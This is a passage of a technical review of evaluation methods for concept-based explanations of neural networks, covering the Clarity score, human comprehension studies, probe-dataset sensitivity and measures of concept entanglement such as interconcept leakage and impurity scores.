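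Panousis and Marcos deliberately leave out recall so that descriptions can be informative without being complete. This is sensible when a user wants the reasons for one prediction and doesn't need a list of every visible feature. But a name fits its score only if the score also rises whenever the feature is present. A "red wing" score that responds to one red wing in ten, and never to anything else, has perfect precision, but a user who takes a low score to mean that the wing is not red will be wrong about nine in ten red wings.

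Including recall could also change the choice of threshold. Based on the averages in the threshold table, the standard CBM detects roughly 40% of the present concepts at a threshold of 0.5 and 60% at 0.3. The lower threshold also has a better F1 score, which combines precision and recall (about 0.56, compared with 0.51), and its accuracy is almost 11 points higher.

Sparsity has a different weakness because it depends on the size of the whole vocabulary, while a reader sees only the active concepts. Ten active concepts give a sparsity of 0.97 on CUB, which has 312 attributes, but 0.90 on SUN, which has 102. Adding 300 concepts that are never active would raise the score without changing any explanation. On CUB, sparsity is also so close to 1 for most models that it has little influence on the Clarity score. If the best gated model had 30 active concepts instead of 11, with the same precision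 and accuracy, its score would fall only from 0.72 to 0.71, although readers would have to check almost three times as many concepts.

Precision is an average over photographs, so it does not show which names fit. A precision of 0.5 can come from ten concepts that are each right half the time, or from five common ones that are always right and five that are always wrong. Calculating precision also requires labels for each photograph, which few datasets have. For CBMs with an open vocabulary, Panousis and Marcos suggest approximating it, for example by altering a feature in the photograph and checking whether the score of the corresponding concept changes.

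### A high score from one uninformative concept

A model can have a high Clarity score without giving a useful explanation. In a hypothetical CBM, the only active concept is "has a beak", which is true of every bird. Precision is 1, and sparsity is 0.997 because 311 of the 312 concepts are inactive. But the score for "has a beak" is a graded number, and the model uses it to encode the species, with 1/200 for the first species, 2/200 for the second, and so on.

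A linear label predictor can read this code. Multiply the score by 200 to get s, and give species number k the total ks − k²/2, which is highest for the k closest to s. For example, if s is 2, species 1, 2 and 3 have totals of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the model picks species 2. If the code is right for 77% of the photographs, the Clarity score is

Clarity = 3 / (1.003 + 1 + 1.299) = 0.91

This is well above the best real model's 0.72, yet the explanation for every prediction is that the bird has a beak. (The label predictor described by Panousis and Marcos has no constants to supply the term −k²/2. A second concept that is true of every bird and always has the same score can take their place, and the result is still 0.91.)

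This happens because precision uses only the yes-or-no version of each concept, whereas the label predictor receives the graded score. Panousis and Marcos interpret low precision as a measurable sign of behaviour similar to leakage. The example is consistent with this, but it shows that high precision can't rule leakage out. The example is contrived, and training the concept predictor on attribute labels makes such a model less likely by pushing all the "has a beak" scores towards 1. A milder version could still arise if a model relied on common attributes whose exact scores differed between species.

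### One combined score or three separate ones

Panousis and Marcos argue for combining sparsity, precision and accuracy because all three are essential, and strength in one can't make up for failure in another. A model with near-perfect accuracy and sparsity but zero precision defeats the purpose of a concept bottleneck. It could still be on the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on every measure, if it were the most accurate. With the harmonic mean, its combined score would be zero. They also report that the combined score follows readers' trust more closely than any component does.

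The argument against relying on a Pareto front is sound, since a front includes every extreme compromise and doesn't choose among them. However, including precision as one of the measures is enough to reveal when it is poor. The failures that Panousis and Marcos describe as invisible occur in comparisons that measure only accuracy and sparsity.

The harmonic mean also follows the weakest-link principle only in part, because a gain in one component can still offset a loss in another when no component is zero. For the best gated model, offsetting a small loss of precision takes a gain in accuracy about twice as large. For the more accurate CLIP model, which has very low precision, it takes a gain about 30 times as large. A strict weakest-link rule would score each model by its lowest component, giving 0.62 to the standard CBM and 0.54 to the gated one, which reverses their order under the harmonic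 mean.

Minimum standards for each component would express the principle more directly. If a user requires a precision of at least 0.5, three of the eight models in the comparison pass: the gated predictor, the standard CBM and the predictor with the 32 highest scores. The gated predictor is the most accurate of the three. For a user who requires a precision of 0.6, only the standard CBM passes. The Clarity score ranks the models the same way for both users. It is convenient, though, when a program must choose a threshold automatically, which is one of the ways Panousis and Marcos use it. They call it a baseline check that doesn't replace assessing a particular application.

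SemanticLens and FADE report their measures separately, and some of their findings depend on this. When Dreyer and colleagues trained an image network with drop-out, which randomly switches off units during training, its units became clearer but also more redundant, with more of them responding to similar things. A combined score might have shown no change. Puri and colleagues found that descriptions based on the words a feature promotes in the output had the highest faithfulness of four methods, at 0.29, and the lowest clarity, at 0.38. Such descriptions may help someone steer a model, but they are poor descriptions of what activates the feature.

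## Clarity to the people who read the explanation

A concept score can match its annotations perfectly and still be of no use to the reader. An annotator with a field guide can mark "notched tail" correctly in every photograph, but someone who doesn't know what a notched tail looks like learns nothing from seeing it in an explanation. Comparing scores with labels can't reveal this, so researchers also test explanations on people. There are three main kinds of test:

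- Rating: people say how clear, consistent or convincing a concept or explanation seems to them.
- Intruder detection: people see several examples, all but one of which strongly activate the same concept, and pick the one that doesn't belong.
- Forward simulation: people see an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Ratings are easy to collect but only record readers' impressions. Intruder detection has a right answer, but it tests whether the examples belong together, not whether the name fits them. Forward simulation comes closest to testing whether readers can use the explanation, although a reader may succeed by adding up the numbers next to the concepts without understanding any of the concepts.

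### The choice of probe dataset

The concepts a reader sees depend partly on the choice of probe dataset, which is separate from the model. A probe dataset is the collection of concept-labelled images that a post-hoc method uses to find out which concepts go with a model's outputs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

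Their simplest method fits a sparse linear model that predicts the network's output from the concept labels. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

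Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why "dog" helps to explain corn fields with one dataset but not the other. Pascal's bedroom images also tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Two other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. One of them, NetDissect, names a neuron after the concept whose labelled regions best overlap the regions that activate the neuron. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two datasets (the appendix counts 69). One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 passed the usual overlap threshold for both names, so few of these differences seem to arise because a neuron responds to both concepts.

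For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained one CAV on each dataset. The vectors separated images with and without the concept well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Vectors this dissimilar can still produce the same concept scores. For example, if two activations are always equal, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same score as each other on every photograph, although their cosine similarity is 0. But a TCAV score depends on how the output changes along the vector, so two such vectors can still lead to different conclusions about whether the concept matters to a class.

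Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of a model's behaviour can be learned from the probe images. They reset the scene network's final layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained network matched 63.7% of those predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. The original final layer would match 100%, so the shortfall comes from what can't be learned from the probe images. For a CBM tested on CUB, whose training and test photographs are similar, the figure was 89.3%.

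Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but concede that few datasets have concept labels. At a minimum, readers need to know which probe dataset an explanation came from. Otherwise they may assume that the concept "dog" in an explanation depends only on the network, when it also depends on the Pascal dataset.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

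Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network detects a bed first and infers the room from it. This would be surprising if beds were harder to recognise than bedrooms. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of an ImageNet network and compared its average precision with that for the scene classes.

They adjusted both figures to the same frequency, because rarity alone lowers precision. Suppose a detector finds 80% of beds and wrongly marks 2% of the other images. Its precision is 82% if one image in ten contains a bed, but only 10% if one in 365 does.

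After the adjustment, the median concept scored 7.6% and the median scene class 37.5%. The gap was wider on CUB, with 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but one method explained it with five concepts that all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Each of the ten scene classes in this comparison had at least one explanatory concept that was harder to learn than the class.

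However, the comparison favours the classes. Their figures come from a network trained to recognise them, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on ready-made features, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Some concepts might be easy to learn with more labels. A network can also use a weak bathtub detector by combining its output with other evidence. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that the network recognises the concept before the class, but they do not show that it ignores the concept.

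### How many concepts a reader can handle

Explanations of this type can be long. In one example, Ramaswamy and colleagues needed 37 weighted concepts to explain why a photograph shows a bedroom, including +4.2 for "bed", −1.5 for "coffee table" and +1.3 for "sky". To find out how many concepts people can handle, they recruited 125 workers on Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

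In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, three groups of participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which concepts were present. The interface used their marks to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and participants then guessed which class the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly leads to the class the model predicted.

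| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give the correct output 25% of the time. For the concept explanations, the prediction in the last column is the class that scores highest given the concepts the participant marked, so it measures how well people recognise concepts more than how well they reason with them. More than a third of these predictions were wrong only because people missed concepts or marked absent ones. In practice, there would also be errors in cases where the explanation disagrees with the model.

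The advantage of eight concepts over example photographs is 4.8 points, but with 25 people in each group and this much variation in the results, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. The study therefore doesn't show that concepts helped more than examples.

People also spent less time on each concept as the list grew, from about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.4 with 32, which may explain part of the drop in recognition. Some of the concepts they missed may be small objects that an annotator labelled but a casual viewer would overlook.

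Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from a separate question that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They showed participants how many of the model's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would reproduce, and asked them to choose the one they preferred. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%, which leaves 12% for four.

No participant tried to use an explanation with 64 concepts, and the table shows no abrupt change at 32. Recognition falls from the shortest lists onward, while prediction stays level. Almost three quarters of the participants preferred 16 concepts or fewer, so 32 is a generous limit. It reflects what lay readers prefer, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that a developer looking for errors might accept a longer list.

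The figure counts all the concepts used for the four classes together, so it is not comparable with an average per class, such as the five concepts that Srivastava and colleagues recommend. Five concepts for each of 200 bird species could add up to hundreds.

### Finding intruders and predicting outputs

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies all three kinds of test to text classifiers. Its model, ECO-Concept, discovers 20 concepts without labels, each of which gives weight to certain words in a text. During training, one language model summarises the passages that activate a concept most. A second uses the summary to highlight the words in new passages that should fit it. The model is penalised more as the difference between these highlights and the concept's own weights grows, so training favours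 concepts that a short description can capture.

In the intruder test, participants had to find the odd one out among four highlighted texts. Those who took the simulation test first classified 20 beer reviews or 20 news articles without help, then predicted the model's output with one method's explanation and stated their confidence. The intruder figures below are averages over seven datasets:

| Explanation | Intruder found | Beer: output predicted | Beer: confidence | News: output predicted | News: confidence |
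|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ECO-Concept | 81% | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |
| Cockatiel | 73% | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ConceptSHAP | 59% | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 57% | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |

ECO-Concept came first in every column that measures performance. It also had the highest ratings for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility on every dataset. But some of its leads were a single answer out of 60, the number collected for each method on each dataset, with three people answering each question. On the beer reviews, ECO-Concept had 59 correct predictions and Cockatiel had 58. In the intruder test, the two also differed by one answer on tweets and by one on scientific citations. The evidence for ECO-Concept is stronger on the film reviews, restaurant reviews and news, where it led by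 four to eight answers.

ProtoTEx's results show that the two tests measure different things. On beer reviews, people found its intruders only 50% of the time, about as often as ConceptSHAP's (48%), yet they predicted the model's output 95% of the time, possibly because the explanations showed how much each concept contributed to each class. A reader could choose the class with more support even if the concepts made no sense. Ramaswamy and colleagues' design avoids this shortcut because readers have to recognise the concepts in the photograph themselves. It would also help to add a control group that sees the same contributions with random names.

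People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. On the beer reviews, they were most confident when they had no explanation, which is also when they made the most mistakes. Sun and colleagues say that their explanations increase trust in the model's predictions, but confidence rose only on the news articles, from 4.44 to 4.55, and fell slightly on the beer reviews.

### Automatic measures of readability

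Human tests are slow, and a sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of units. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, looked for automatic substitutes. Their readability measures collect the words that activate a concept most across a large body of text, then calculate how similar those words are to one another. The most successful measure, EmbCos, averages the cosine similarity between the words' embeddings. "North", "west", "eastern" and "southern" would score high, and "gap", "going", "maybe" and "True" low. The same calculation works for the words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce.

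To check these measures, three people rated the readability of 200 concepts from a small language model, half of them individual neurons and half sparse autoencoder units. The raters agreed well, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77 for the activating words and 0.75 for the promoted words. EmbCos had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings of activating words. This is lower than the agreement between raters, but high enough to make EmbCos a reasonable filter for large sets of concepts.

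An alternative in which GPT-4 describes a concept and then predicts its activations did almost as well, at 0.54, and slightly better by another type of correlation (0.70 against 0.68). But it cost about a dollar per concept, and its scores varied too much when Li and colleagues repeated the test. For the promoted words, its scores correlated only weakly with people's judgments, with a Spearman correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.80 for EmbCos.

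Like the clarity measure in SemanticLens, EmbCos doesn't depend on the concept's name and may undervalue abstract concepts.

For faithfulness, Li and colleagues remove a concept from the activations h and measure how much the output changes. If v is the concept's direction, the smallest change that brings its score to zero is

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

For the "striped" CAV (1, 0) and a photograph with activations (2.5, 4), this gives (0, 4). Measures of faithfulness had correlations of only 0.0 to 0.3 with measures of readability, so choosing the most readable concepts doesn't select those that affect the output most. Li and colleagues compared the faithfulness measures only with one another and found an average correlation of about 0.5. Asking people would not have resolved this, because a reader can't tell from a list of words what the model does with the concept.

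### Trust and the Clarity score

Panousis and Marcos tested whether their Clarity score, which combines sparsity, precision and task accuracy, reflects what people think of an explanation. They ran eight models on 100 CUB photographs and recruited 50 participants, who didn't need to know anything about birds. Each participant saw 30 photographs with the concepts that one of the models had used and each concept's contribution, shown in green if it supported the prediction and red if it opposed it. Participants then judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 (almost sure it's wrong) to 2 (almost sure it's right).

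Trust is the average of these answers for each model. Its correlations with other measures, across the eight models, were:

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity score | 0.975 |
| Geometric mean of the three components | 0.967 |
| Precision | 0.940 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three components | 0.912 |
| Sparsity | 0.632 |
| Accuracy | −0.468 |

Panousis and Marcos conclude that the Clarity score captures how people evaluate explanations better than its components do. The participants gave about 1,500 answers, but each correlation was calculated from only eight averages. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 0.996 for the Clarity score and 0.70 to 0.99 for precision. The intervals overlap heavily, so they give little basis for preferring one to the other. For accuracy the interval is −0.88 to 0.35, which includes zero, so there may be no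 negative relationship.

The eight models also form two groups, and the published figures suggest that each has four models. Models with a concept predictor trained on attribute labels averaged 0.789 for trust and 0.561 for Clarity. Models that take their concept scores from CLIP averaged −0.033 and 0.249. Even if all models within a group had identical trust, the published spread of Clarity scores would have produced a correlation of about 0.95. Most of the 0.975 correlation therefore reflects the difference between trained predictors and CLIP, and any measure that clearly separates the two groups would also correlate strongly with trust.

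Changing the weights of the three components also has little effect. Panousis and Marcos found correlations of up to 0.983 with other weights, and the same 0.975 with sparsity left out. They see this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the study can't show which weights are right or whether sparsity belongs in the score.

The strong result for precision is plausible because someone who can't identify the species can still see whether the bird has the red bill on the list. If the list matches the photograph, it is natural to assume the model got the species right too. The study is good evidence that lay readers notice wrong concepts and trust a model less because of them.

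### Being right to trust

An explanation can raise trust in wrong predictions as well as in correct ones. Suppose a model identifies 70 of 100 birds correctly, and two groups of readers see different explanations of the same predictions:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions trusted | 63 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Wrong predictions trusted | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| All predictions trusted | 90% | 62% |
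| Readers' judgements that are right | 66% | 80% |

Explanation A ranks higher than B on average trust, even though only B helps people notice the model's mistakes. Readers of A would do better to ignore it and trust every prediction, which would make them right 70% of the time.

Panousis and Marcos argue that users can't reliably judge whether a model is correct when its explanations have a low Clarity score. They asked participants to make this judgment, but report only the average answers, not how often the answers were right. The existing data should be enough to find out, because CUB gives the true species for all 100 photographs. For each model, one could take every pair of one correct and one wrong prediction and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct prediction received more trust. A share of 0.5 would mean that trust carries no information about correctness.

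A new study could also separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model. In the original study, each model had its own concepts, accuracy and mistakes, so differences in trust could come from any of them. Participants could instead judge the same predictions from one model, half of them wrong, under randomly assigned conditions: an explanation with the original names, one with the same names swapped among the concepts, or no explanation. The analysis would compare each judgement with whether the prediction was correct, and account for some participants being more trusting and some birds being easier to judge. If participants spot mistakes equally well with the swapped names, any benefit of the explanation does not come from the original names.

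## Entanglement between concepts

A reader who sees "red wing" and "cone-shaped beak" in an explanation will take them for two pieces of evidence. If both scores rise whenever either feature is present, the explanation counts the same evidence twice. Researchers call this entanglement, but they use the word for four different things:

| What overlaps | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the world | Men with beards often wear neckties | Mutual information between the true labels |
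| Concept vectors | The CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions | Cosine similarity |
| Concept scores | The "beard" score reveals more about neckties than a real beard does | Interconcept leakage, impurity scores |
| Concepts under erasure | Removing "beard" from the activations makes neckties harder to detect | Interference |

Concept labels can share information even when a network represents the concepts separately. In an invented example, half of a set of portraits show a beard, half show a necktie, and 75% show both or neither. A network's layer produces two numbers. The first is 1 if there is a beard and 0 if not, and the second does the same for neckties. Each number depends on only one concept, but the labels still have 0.19 bits of mutual information because beards and neckties tend to occur together.

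### Concept vectors that point the same way

In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that CAVs for correlated concepts such as these are often similar. Suppose a network stores the two concepts in separate numbers, the first being 1 when there is a beard and 0 otherwise, and the second doing the same for neckties. An analyst calculates the "beard" CAV as the average activation with a beard minus the average without one. The average of the first number rises from 0 to 1, and the average of the second rises from 0.25 to 0.75 because neckties are more common among bearded men. The "beard" CAV is therefore (1, 0.5). By the same reasoning, the "necktie" CAV is (0.5, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.8.

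*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the CAV for one concept as entangled with a second concept if every image that contains the second concept has a higher inner product with the CAV than every image that doesn't. This condition is very strict. In the example, the "beard" CAV doesn't count as entangled with neckties, because a portrait with only a necktie scores 0.5 on it and a portrait with only a beard scores 1. A graded version would compare each image that has a necktie with each image that doesn't and give the share of pairs in which the necktie image scores higher, which is 94% here. But even the perfect "beard" vector (1, 0) reaches 75% if equal scores count as half, because beards and neckties co-occur. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues use average cosine similarities.

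Entangled vectors can distort importance scores. Suppose a class output depends only on the second number, which represents neckties. A small step along the "beard" CAV also increases that number, so the output rises for every photograph. The TCAV score for "beard" is then 1, although beards have no effect on the output.

Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated the effect with networks trained on versions of their synthetic Elements dataset. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangles only occurred together, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

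Nicolson and colleagues then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the balanced version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so they think it is unlikely to have used colour. This is plausible but not certain, because red is reliable evidence of a triangle in that version, and a network could give it some weight without making any errors. Showing the network red striped squares would test this more directly.

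CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often pointed away from each other, with negative cosine similarities, so the "red" CAV also encoded "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking such expected relations before trusting a TCAV score. For example, in skin-cancer images, the CAVs for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should be less similar to each other than to those for other concepts. They could still come out similar if the analyst trains both against images without streaks, because each can then separate its examples by detecting streaks of any kind.

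### Scores that share more information than the concepts do

Overlap between concept scores is only a fault if it exceeds the overlap between the concepts themselves. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed interconcept leakage (ICL) to measure the excess. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it in this form, where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of two concepts and t₁ and t₂ are their true values:

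ICL = max(0, (I(s₁; s₂) − I(t₁; t₂)) / √(H(s₁)H(s₂)))

I is mutual information and H is entropy. Suppose two concepts are independent and each is present in half of the photographs, but the model's yes-or-no scores for them agree on 90% of the photographs. Each score has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing one score leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the scores share 0.53 bits. The true concepts share none, so ICL is 0.53. If the true concepts also agree on 90% of the photographs, they too share 0.53 bits, and ICL is 0.

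Entangled scores can still have perfect concept accuracy, as in the portraits example. The "beard" CAV (1, 0.5) gives 0 for a portrait with neither feature, 0.5 for a necktie alone, 1 for a beard alone and 1.5 for both, so a threshold of 0.75 identifies every beard correctly. But the presence of a necktie can also be read from the exact "beard" score, and the presence of a beard from the exact "necktie" score. ICL is 0 for the yes-or-no scores and 0.90 for the exact ones. A label predictor that receives the exact scores can use this extra information.

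Training a model mainly to predict the label can produce entangled concept scores. Parisini and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on a task where the label is positive if at least one of two concepts is present. When they gave the concept error little weight in training, the score for the first concept strongly indicated both the second concept and the label.

Some of the information shared between scores is about the label, which concept-task leakage measures. The two kinds of leakage often increase together. Moreau and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between them in CBMs that classify news articles from text and images. But the ICL can also change alone. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of a severe lung condition, a model that used clinical context had lower ICL than the alternatives but nearly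 the same concept-task leakage.

A model can also have a low ICL even though its concepts don't explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an ICL of 0.012 for a standard CBM, 0.024 for a model that represents each concept by a vector, and 0.041 for one that predicts a probability distribution for each concept. An energy-based CBM scored 0.000, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its well-separated concept scores don't explain its predictions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

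### Impurity scores

Measures of disentanglement predate CBMs and come from research on models meant to learn the independent factors behind an image, such as an object's shape and position. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, argue that these measures are unsuitable for named concepts. Many count any dependence between concepts as a defect, although real concepts, including those in CUB, are often correlated. The measures also tend to assume that each concept is represented by one number, can miss information hidden in graded scores, and sometimes require a way to generate new images from chosen factors.

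Their alternative, the oracle impurity score (OIS), uses the true concepts as the standard of comparison:

OIS = 2‖P − O‖ / k

Here k is the number of concepts. Each entry of the table P measures how well a small non-linear model predicts one concept's true label from another concept's score or, on the diagonal, from the concept's own score. The table O contains the same measurements when the model receives true labels instead of scores. Both tables use the AUC. Among all pairs of one example with the concept and one without, this is the share in which the model ranks the example with the concept higher, so guessing gives 0.5. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

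For the portraits, a true "beard" label predicts neckties with an AUC of 0.75, while the exact score from the "beard" CAV predicts them with an AUC of 1. The same holds with the two concepts swapped. Each score also predicts its own concept perfectly. The two differences of 0.25 give an OIS of 2 × √(0.0625 + 0.0625) / 2, or 0.35. With the separate vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the OIS would be 0.

OIS can also reveal swapped names, which ICL can miss. Suppose two independent concepts each have a score that predicts them perfectly, but the names of the two scores are swapped. ICL stays at 0 because it only compares the amount of shared information. OIS reaches its maximum of 1 because each score predicts the concept it is named after no better than guessing, and the other concept perfectly.

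Information about a concept can also be spread over many scores that each predict it only weakly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score (NIS) to measure this. For each true concept, they exclude the scores whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold and try to predict the concept from the remaining scores. NIS averages the AUC of these predictions over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means that the remaining scores predict the concepts no better than chance.

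Unlike OIS, NIS doesn't subtract the correlation in the true labels. If two concepts each occur in half of the photographs and are both present or both absent in 90% of them, their correlation is 0.8. Even with perfect scores, once the threshold passes 0.8, the score for one concept counts as "remaining" and predicts the other with an AUC of 0.9. The AUC is 0.5 at lower thresholds, so NIS is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.58, while OIS is 0. On a dataset with correlated concepts, a NIS above 0.5 should therefore be compared with the value for the true labels.

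Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, used both scores to test a training penalty that limits how much information the concept scores keep about the photograph. These are some of their results on CUB, apparently multiplied by 100:

| Model | OIS | OIS with penalty | NIS | NIS with penalty | OIS after removing half the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
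| Joint CBM, graded scores | 4.69 | 2.00 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 16.29 |
| Independent CBM, yes-or-no scores | 3.77 | 3.69 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 14.27 |
| ProbCBM (predicts distributions) | 4.30 | 2.57 | 64.2 | 59.8 | 16.01 |
| AR-CBM (predicts concepts in sequence) | 3.90 | 2.72 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 14.16 |
| IntCEM (represents concepts by vectors) | 8.74 | 6.07 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 20.85 |

The last column shows models trained without the penalty and without the half of the concepts that best predict the species. IntCEM has almost twice the OIS of the joint CBM, but concept accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it is about 95% for both.

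Galliamov and colleagues' penalty makes almost no difference to the independent CBM, although they say it reduces leakage substantially in every scenario. When they removed a random half of the concepts, that model's OIS rose slightly with the penalty, from 12.31 to 12.60.

The independent CBM also shows that OIS measures more than leaked information. This model learns its concepts without the species labels and passes only yes-or-no scores to the label predictor. But its OIS is close to the joint CBM's, probably because wrong scores also differ from the true labels. Its OIS rises almost as much as the others' after half the concepts are removed, so leaked species information is unlikely to be the main cause of that rise.

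*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that concept scores can also get a low OIS by merely reproducing the correlations in the dataset. If every red-winged bird in a dataset has a cone-shaped beak and no other bird does, a "red wing" score that responds only to beaks has an OIS of 0. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that neither impurity score distinguished models that used the right part of an image from models that used other parts.

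### What erasing one concept does to another

An analyst may want to remove a concept from a network's activations, for example to stop a classifier from using gender when it predicts a person's profession. Entanglement then matters because the removal may damage other concepts. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure this with two error rates. They first find a concept subspace, which is the set of directions that represents a concept and may consist of a single vector. For a gender subspace, the error rates are:

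- Purity: the error rate of a classifier that predicts profession from the gender subspace alone. High values are better, and the best possible is the error rate of always guessing the most common profession.
- Interference: the error rate of a classifier that predicts profession after the removal of the gender subspace. Low values are better, and the best possible is the error rate with the full activations.

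The two can disagree. In the portraits, a linear classifier that sees only the score on the "beard" CAV (1, 0.5) gets neckties wrong in 12.5% of cases. Guessing would be wrong in 50%, so purity is poor. But after the analyst removes this CAV, a linear classifier can still identify every necktie, so interference is 0%, the best possible value. (The gap between portraits with and without neckties does shrink by more than half, so errors would be more likely in noisy data.)

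Purity also depends on the real correlation. The perfect "beard" vector (1, 0) has a purity of only 25%, because knowing whether there is a beard is enough to guess the necktie correctly in 75% of cases. Interference has a similar limit if the erasure is complete. A method that removes everything that could help predict beards must also remove some information about neckties, because anyone who could predict neckties perfectly could still guess beards correctly in 75% of cases. A yes-or-no prediction of neckties from what is left can be right in at most 75% of cases. Naowarat and colleagues accept that high purity and low interference are impossible for concepts that are fundamentally entangled.

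The results also depend on how the analyst finds the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues compared two methods on BERT, a language model, using biographies labelled with 2 genders and 28 professions. The subspaces from logistic regression and from LEACE, a method designed for erasure, both predicted gender as well as the full activations did. However, removing the LEACE subspace left almost no gender information, while removing the logistic regression subspace left much of it. BERT's activations evidently contain gender information in more than one subspace. Two concept vectors may therefore be far apart when one method is used to find them but not when another is.

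In one study of a speech model, the subspaces for speech sounds were separate from information about the speaker. The subspaces for speakers were also separate from speech sounds, but removing them left some information about unfamiliar speakers in the model's representations. A subspace can therefore be separate from other concepts without containing all the information about its own.

### Dividing shared variance among concepts

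Cosine similarities and ICL compare concepts two at a time. An analyst auditing a network for reliance on irrelevant features may have dozens of correlated concepts and want to know how much each one matters given all the others. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this by dividing up the variance of a layer's activations.

ICON first combines the concept labels and the outcome into uncorrelated components that account for variation in the activations. It then assigns each component's variance to the original concepts. When two concepts could account for the same variance, ICON assigns all of it to the one that contributes more strongly. As a simplified example, suppose only neckties can explain 20% of a layer's variance, only beards can explain 5%, and either could explain another 10%. ICON gives neckties 30% and beards 5%, while an even split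 would give them 25% and 10%. It reports the remaining 65% as unexplained, a sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images where they knew how much each concept mattered. They measured the distance between the estimated and true shares of importance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for complete disagreement. In the two internal layers they tested, ICON's average distance was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. Its main advantage was in rejecting irrelevant concepts. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear classifiers gave to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's estimates grew by a factor of at most 1.2. At the network's final output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON.

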